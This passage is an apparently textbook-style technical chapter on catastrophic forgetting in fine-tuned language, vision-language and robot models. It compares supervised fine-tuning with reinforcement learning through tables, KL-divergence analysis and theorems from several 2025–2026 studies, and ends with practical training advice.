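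A robot can also appear to remember a task because the test closely matches the stored examples. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model by imitation on four LIBERO task sets, drawing half of each batch from earlier tasks. They tested it in the original scenes and in versions with changes to, for example, the camera angle, lighting or starting position.

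| Task set | Forgetting in original scenes | Forgetting in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Object | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Goal | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

These are average drops in success rate, where 0.40 means 40 percentage points. The model was already worse in changed scenes just after learning each task, but the table includes only later losses. Success in changed scenes often fell to nearly zero after one or two more tasks. Ruiz and colleagues could still recover the positions of the gripper and the object from the model's internal activity, but only by fitting a new readout to those scenes. Some useful information had therefore survived in a form the model may no longer have been able to use. Replay had protected each task mainly under the conditions in the buffer, so a robot that will work in varied conditions needs retention tests that vary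 them too.

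## Supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning: which keeps more

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a pre-trained model to a new task by training it to imitate correct answers, while reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Most direct comparisons have found that reinforcement learning does less damage to the model's other abilities. The robot experiments of Hu and colleagues, described earlier, were an extreme case. Researchers disagree about why, and in 2026 two groups found tasks on which reinforcement learning also causes heavy forgetting.

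### Comparisons at the same new-task accuracy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models. Reinforcement learning used the same prompts and GRPO without a reference penalty, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

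To allow for differences in how well the models learned the new task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with marked drops in old-task scores. Larger SFT models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started from higher scores on the chemistry questions but showed the same trade-off.

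Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in *Retaining by Doing*, using the gain and drop measures described earlier. The answers they used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The classic REINFORCE algorithm is simpler than GRPO because it does not compare each answer with the others in its group.

| Gain / drop, in points | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
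| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO learned far more than SFT with no measurable forgetting, so learning little cannot explain its low forgetting there. SFT did gain more than GRPO on instruction following. Training on the puzzles with SFT also damaged the model's ordinary conversation. On a chat benchmark, the original Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons, compared with 42.0% after GRPO on the puzzles and none after SFT.

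### On-policy data or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared GRPO and SFT with two other methods on the chemistry questions. "1–0 Reinforce" trains on the model's own right answers and ignores the wrong ones. SimPO trains on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers from other sources.

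| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed, from outside | SFT: much more forgetting | SimPO: much more forgetting |

Forgetting depended on the source of the answers, not on the use of negative examples. The REINFORCE results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this, although REINFORCE caused somewhat more forgetting than GRPO on instruction following.

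The reference penalty does not explain the advantage either. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal did not use one, and when Chen and colleagues removed theirs, gains and drops stayed about the same except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

### How well the KL divergence predicts forgetting

Reinforcement learning also keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the original. Let π₀ be the original model and π the fine-tuned one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal propose that KL(π₀‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on old tasks.

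One experiment compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on a small network that could be trained hundreds of times. The network first learned two tasks together, recognising items of clothing and naming a digit with the same parity as the one pictured. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as right. The network then trained only on parity, and the experiment measured how much it forgot about clothing. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose labels at random, using 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning accepted any label of the right parity.

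Forgetting followed a single curve across all the methods when plotted against KL(π₀‖π), with an R² of 0.96. The fit was nearly as good for KL(π‖π₀), at 0.93. R² was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved, and about 0.5 for changes in the network's internal activity. In the language models, R² for KL(π₀‖π) was 0.71.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their smaller models, tasks and methods, KL(π₀‖π) had a correlation of 0.52 with the drop, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. A Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles reached a KL(π₀‖π) of 70.6 without any drop, while a Qwen model fine-tuned on general knowledge lost 14 points at a KL(π₀‖π) of only 3.0. They estimated each value from 100 examples, which adds noise, but the measure clearly cannot rank runs on different tasks. It is better suited to comparing runs that share a model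 and a task.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this limit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on forgetting that uses prompts from the old task instead of the new one. Let π_old be the model just after the old task, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and B the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Then

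change in average old-task reward ≤ B × √[(H/2) × average KL(π_old‖π) per token].

With B = 1, answers of 100 tokens and an average KL(π_old‖π) of 0.0002 per token, the old success rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the bound rises to 32 points, which makes it loose for long reasoning. Measuring KL on the new task's prompts requires no old data, but it can replace measuring KL on the old task's prompts only when the two sets of prompts are similar.

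### Labels that beat reinforcement learning

If closeness to π₀ is what matters, SFT on labels close to π₀ should do as well as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this on the parity task, where they could calculate the best labels exactly. Among the distributions that always give a correct answer, they chose the q that minimised KL(π₀‖q) and drew "oracle" labels from it. SFT on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. SFT on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results.

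The oracle in effect keeps the original model's preferences among right answers. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 45% of the time, B 5% of the time, and C 50% of the time, where A and B are right and C is wrong. Here are three ways it could become 99% accurate.

| After training | A | B | C | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B keep their 9-to-1 ratio | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
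| B almost disappears | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.74 | 1.80 |
| The model imitates a teacher who prefers B | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1% | 2.91 | 4.56 |

All three are equally accurate, but imitating the teacher changes the model much more, so even a teacher's correct answers can require a large change.

### What the theorem proves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also give a theorem that explains why reinforcement learning should stay close. It treats training as a repeated pair of steps:

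1. Keep only the right answers from the current policy π_t. This gives the distribution q that minimises KL(q‖π_t) among all distributions that are always right.
2. Move the policy towards q by minimising KL(q‖π).

Under the theorem's assumptions, the process converges to the policy that minimises KL(π‖π₀) among all the perfectly accurate policies the model can represent. The set of possible answers must be finite, and the reward must be 0 or 1. The policies the model can represent must form an exponential family, which the policies of a neural network generally do not. At least one policy the model can represent must be perfectly accurate. The second step must be exact, or its errors must add up to a finite total.

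Two of these assumptions conflict if read literally, because a policy that gives every answer some probability can't be perfect if any answer is wrong. The result is best understood as describing a limit that training approaches.

Ordinary gradient steps may not satisfy the condition on errors either. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, a plain policy-gradient step raises A's score nine times as much as B's, because A is nine times as likely. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows, whereas the theorem's solution keeps it fixed. Favouring already common answers in this way can lose coverage.

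The theorem also minimises KL(π‖π₀), while the predictor is KL(π₀‖π). If the model could set its probabilities for each prompt separately, this difference would matter little for choosing between right answers, because keeping their original proportions minimises both divergences at any given accuracy. But shared weights may rule out that solution, and the two divergences can then rank policies differently, because only KL(π₀‖π) becomes infinite if B's probability falls to zero.

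KL(π₀‖π) also rises when the model simply gets better at the new task. If A and B keep their ratio and C falls from 1% to 0.01%, KL(π₀‖π) rises from 1.6 to 3.9, while KL(π‖π₀) rises only from 0.64 to 0.69. For a perfect model, KL(π₀‖π) is infinite unless the original was perfect too. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the predictor is small. The link between the theorem and the predictor is an experimental finding, supported by the parity task, where both directions predicted forgetting well. The theorem also doesn't explain why moving away from π₀ on new prompts should damage old abilities, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal leave as an open question.

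### One peak or two

*Retaining by Doing* explains the same difference using KL(π*‖π) and KL(π‖π*), where π* is the ideal policy, the reward-weighted optimum derived earlier. SFT on answers from π* minimises the first, and reinforcement learning with a reference penalty minimises the second. *Retaining by Doing* calls KL(π*‖π) the "forward" KL, whereas *RL's Razor* uses that term for KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the original model.

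The usual intuition is that SFT keeps more. SFT minimises KL(π*‖π), which heavily penalises a policy for missing anything that π* does, so the policy should spread out to cover both old and new behaviour. RL minimises KL(π‖π*), which allows a policy to cover one part of π* and leave out the rest. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves on a line. The ideal policy had a large peak near −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They measured how much the learner's curve overlapped each peak, from 0 to 1, and stopped once its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

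The intuition held when the learner was a single bell curve. Overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 when training minimized KL(π*‖π) and by 0.70 when it minimized KL(π‖π*). The result reversed when the learner started with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. Minimizing KL(π*‖π) then reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while minimizing KL(π‖π*) moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact.

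A large language model can behave in many different ways, so the version with two peaks is probably the closer comparison. But reinforcement learning avoids forgetting in that version only if the spare peak starts fairly near its target. When Chen and colleagues moved the target further away, reinforcement learning began to forget too. The supervised learner was also trained only on samples from the new peak, so some of its forgetting may come from the missing old data rather than the direction of the divergence.

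### How fresh the model's own answers must be

Generating answers once takes less compute than generating new ones at every step. Chen and colleagues tried this by sampling five answers per prompt from the original model and fine-tuning it on the correct ones. The model still forgot a great deal. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 34.6 points after training on general knowledge this way, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

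This is a problem for the simplest reading of the oracle experiment, which implies that the original model's right answers should be close to ideal because they keep its own preferences, as the oracle labels do. A likely explanation is that a few long answers are a poor sample of everything the model might write. Repeated training on them can make the model fit their exact wording, which moves it away from π₀. The parity task hardly has this problem because it has only ten possible labels. A good source of answers therefore does not guarantee low forgetting, which depends on where the model ends up after training.

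Refreshing the answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts) was enough to fix most of this. In tests on two Qwen models, SFT with refreshed data caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, though it sometimes needed more epochs to reach that accuracy. SFT on answers saved throughout a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

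### Selective updates

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another.

| Method | Final average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Average of best scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.0 | 10.4 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 2.3 | 62.3 |
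| RLOO | 59.6 | 2.1 | 61.7 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | 3.8 | 57.7 |
| SFT on all tasks together | 62.9 | – | – |

RLOO and ReMax are other reinforcement learning algorithms. The last column, which adds forgetting back to final accuracy, shows that SFT and GRPO reached similar peaks. But GRPO learned one set of medical images much less well, finishing at 41% compared with 62% for SFT. SFT also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*.

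The three studies disagree about why reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say the original 2025 version of the third study credits negative examples, an explanation their four-way test contradicts. Chen and colleagues say it credits the way the algorithm calculates advantages, and they cite REINFORCE as evidence against that. The revised version of June 2026 argues that reinforcement learning updates selectively. GRPO gets no reward gradient from a prompt whose answers all score the same, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the given answer even when the model has already mastered the prompt or is far from solving it.

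This account overlaps with the one based on on-policy data. Even 1–0 Reinforce, which always reinforces right answers, does not on average change how the model responds to a prompt it always gets right, because the updates towards its own sampled answers cancel out. But selectivity does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Lai and colleagues removed prompts that the model had failed in every trial attempt, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Those prompts should have contributed little at first, although some could have become solvable later in training.

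The experiments also show why a reference penalty can still be useful. Without it, GRPO reached almost the same final accuracy, but training became unstable on the later tasks and needed several restarts. On a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the score of the model trained without the penalty fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when it reasoned before answering.

### Fitting a teacher's style

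Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, argue that SFT can cause errors on old tasks even when every demonstration is right, because the model also learns how the teacher words its answers. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one. SFT trains the model to copy that preference, while a reward for correctness is the same for all three.

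A preference for certain wordings can change which answer scores highest. Suppose that on an old prompt, both wordings of the right answer score 1.0 and both wordings of the wrong answer score 0.6. Learning a teacher's style on a new task might raise one wording of the wrong answer by 0.5 and lower the other by 0.5. The wrong answer's average score is still 0.6, but one of its wordings now scores 1.1, above the right answer's 1.0.

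Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple linear model that produces one token. Training starts from a model that is perfect on the old task and has no preference between wordings. The proof also requires that the new prompts differ on average from a neutral input and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other. With unlimited data, SFT then causes errors on both tasks for part of training, while reinforcement learning causes none. With small enough steps, the SFT errors disappear if training continues long enough. In simulations of eight tasks with 25 examples each, reinforcement learning also made some errors, but fewer than SFT.

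The account explains why two sets of correct labels caused different amounts of forgetting on the parity task. It is also compatible with the predictor, since adopting a teacher's style increases KL(π₀‖π) without improving accuracy. However, the theorem assumes that models have no stylistic preferences before fine-tuning, and real models have strong ones. An outside teacher's style also cannot explain why models forgot so much after SFT on their own answers.

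### Tasks on which reinforcement learning forgets heavily

Later results have been mixed. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several reasoning models with versions that had further reinforcement learning in its appendix, and reports negligible loss of instruction following. But Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies used tasks that may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They tested five recent, less familiar tasks, including medical images, navigation and financial charts, and found that both SFT and reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting when models were trained on the tasks one after another.

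Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, used three of these tasks and trained on only one at a time. They measured the largest relative fall in score on any of ten benchmarks. The table shows results after training on questions about medical images.

| Largest fall on one benchmark (%) | Qwen3-VL-2B | InternVL3.5-1B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.4 | 56.6 | 13.4 |
| GRPO with a reference penalty | 36.0 | 25.6 | 52.7 |
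| Random-token anchors | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The Qwen model trained with GRPO largely lost the ability to count objects in pictures, although its explanations remained fluent. Its scores on science and reasoning benchmarks rose in the same runs, so its average hardly changed. SFT still caused more forgetting than GRPO, with one benchmark score falling 78.8%.

How far training moves a model from the original may explain much of the disagreement. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with a network that had learned only to recognise clothing, and GRPO cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. In *RL's Razor*, the network had already trained on both tasks, so it could improve at parity with a small change. An unfamiliar task requires a larger change, as in the simulation where the new peak was far away. Modality may also matter, since four text-only models forgot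 much less than the vision-language models. Most of these results come from one run per setting, though three runs of one setting led to the same conclusions.

The remedy in the last row of the table uses no real data. Before training, it records the original model's next-token predictions on 1,280 sequences of random tokens. During training, a penalty keeps the new model's predictions on those sequences close to the recorded ones, with more weight on places where the original model's probability was split among a few tokens. Added to SFT, the penalty reduced the 78.8% fall to 9.1%, the largest that remained on any benchmark across the three Qwen sizes and three tasks. It added about 11% to training time. Random text seems to work because it reveals general drift. According to the paper's theory, real examples are still necessary for abilities closely related to the new task.

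### Learning from demonstrations without a reward

Many tasks have good demonstrations but no automatic way to score answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) turns demonstrations into on-policy training by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt x and a demonstration c, while the student receives only the prompt.

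1. The student writes an answer.
2. At each token of that answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

In theory, the method minimises KL(π(·|x)‖π(·|x, c)), from student to teacher. In practice, the opposite order, KL(π(·|x, c)‖π(·|x)), worked best.

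Self-distillation depends on the model being able to use a demonstration it has just read. In a test on software tools, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with the matching demonstration. The demonstration contained an answer, but the model's reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases the researchers read. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than one trained by SFT did, with a KL(π‖π₀) of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When one model learned three skills in sequence, it retained all of them with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost much of each skill once it moved on to the next.

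*iSDFT* (2026) points out that this approach treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at every token, which favours learning over retention. If a demonstration is misleading, the student will learn the misleading behaviour too.

### Repairing or preventing losses from SFT

Reinforcement learning after SFT sometimes restores what SFT removed. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used SFT to train a model only on counterexamples to false statements. The model's score on a standard mathematics benchmark rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its recognition of true theorems fell from 0.27 to zero. Changing the reward for declining to give a counterexample during later reinforcement learning raised recognition to 0.66, even though the training data contained no true theorems.

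The paper argues that this was not ordinary forgetting, partly because the score ended far above where it began. The model had probably learned to produce a counterexample to everything, and the new reward corrected that habit. If a model has lost the knowledge itself, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, so relying on a later stage to repair the damage is risky.

An alternative is to prepare the model before fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains a model to earn high reward even after small changes to its policy, by maximising the reward of the worst policy within a limited KL divergence. Across several models, this reduced the loss of safe behaviour during later fine-tuning, whether by SFT or reinforcement learning.

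### Why a model can keep old abilities and lose training problems

The claim that reinforcement learning forgets little does not contradict the losses inside reinforcement learning runs described earlier, because the two findings come from different tests. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* compare reinforcement learning with SFT by training on one task and measuring average scores on others. Shen and colleagues follow individual problems of the kind the model is training on, and compare each checkpoint with the best earlier one. A model can keep its general knowledge and still stop solving a mathematics problem that it solved 200 steps ago. Staying close to π₀ does not protect skills learned during the run, for the same reason that a reference penalty does not, and KL(π₀‖π) could even fall as such a skill disappears.

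On-policy data can contribute to both results. Training on its own answers keeps the model near its current behaviour, which helps abilities outside the task. But as the model changes, so do its answers, and older solutions drop out of the training data. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on programming problems, a Llama model trained on answers in their original order fitted the newest ones about as well as one trained on shuffled answers, but its loss on older answers stopped falling and began to rise. Mixing in earlier answers raised pass@64 by 0.7 to 7.2 points in all six combinations of model and subject. Choosing reinforcement learning over SFT therefore does not remove the need for replay or for methods such as ReMind and RLoop.

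### Choosing how to train

If a reliable automatic check exists and the model sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning is the better default for keeping other abilities. Sampling answers to the training prompts before deciding can show how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight answers has an 8% chance of containing a right one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. When the success rate is this low, larger groups or easier prompts can be enough to get training started.

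If the model never succeeds, on-policy reinforcement learning cannot begin to improve it, because every answer earns the same reward. A quick next test is to show the model a demonstration in the prompt. If it then succeeds, self-distillation can teach it to do so without the demonstration. If it still fails, it needs outside information, usually through a short stage of SFT on worked solutions. That stage should end once the model succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to work. The model's old abilities should be tested before reinforcement learning begins, so that any damage can be traced to the right stage.

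When SFT is the only option, a low learning rate and some replay of old data are sensible starting points. If the model can already produce acceptable answers, regenerating them every epoch is better than generating them once. Any comparison of methods should be made at the same new-task accuracy.

KL(π₀‖π) is a useful warning sign of forgetting and is simple to estimate. The original model generates a fixed set of answers to new-task prompts, and the estimate at each checkpoint is the average of ln π₀(y|x) − ln π(y|x) over those answers. A sharp rise compared with other runs on the same task is a reason to test old abilities sooner. The estimate can't replace those tests, which should report the worst benchmark score as well as the average and include skills that seem unrelated to the new task. For a vision-language model learning something unfamiliar, the tests are essential even with reinforcement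 learning, and random-token anchors are worth trying if the tests show a loss.
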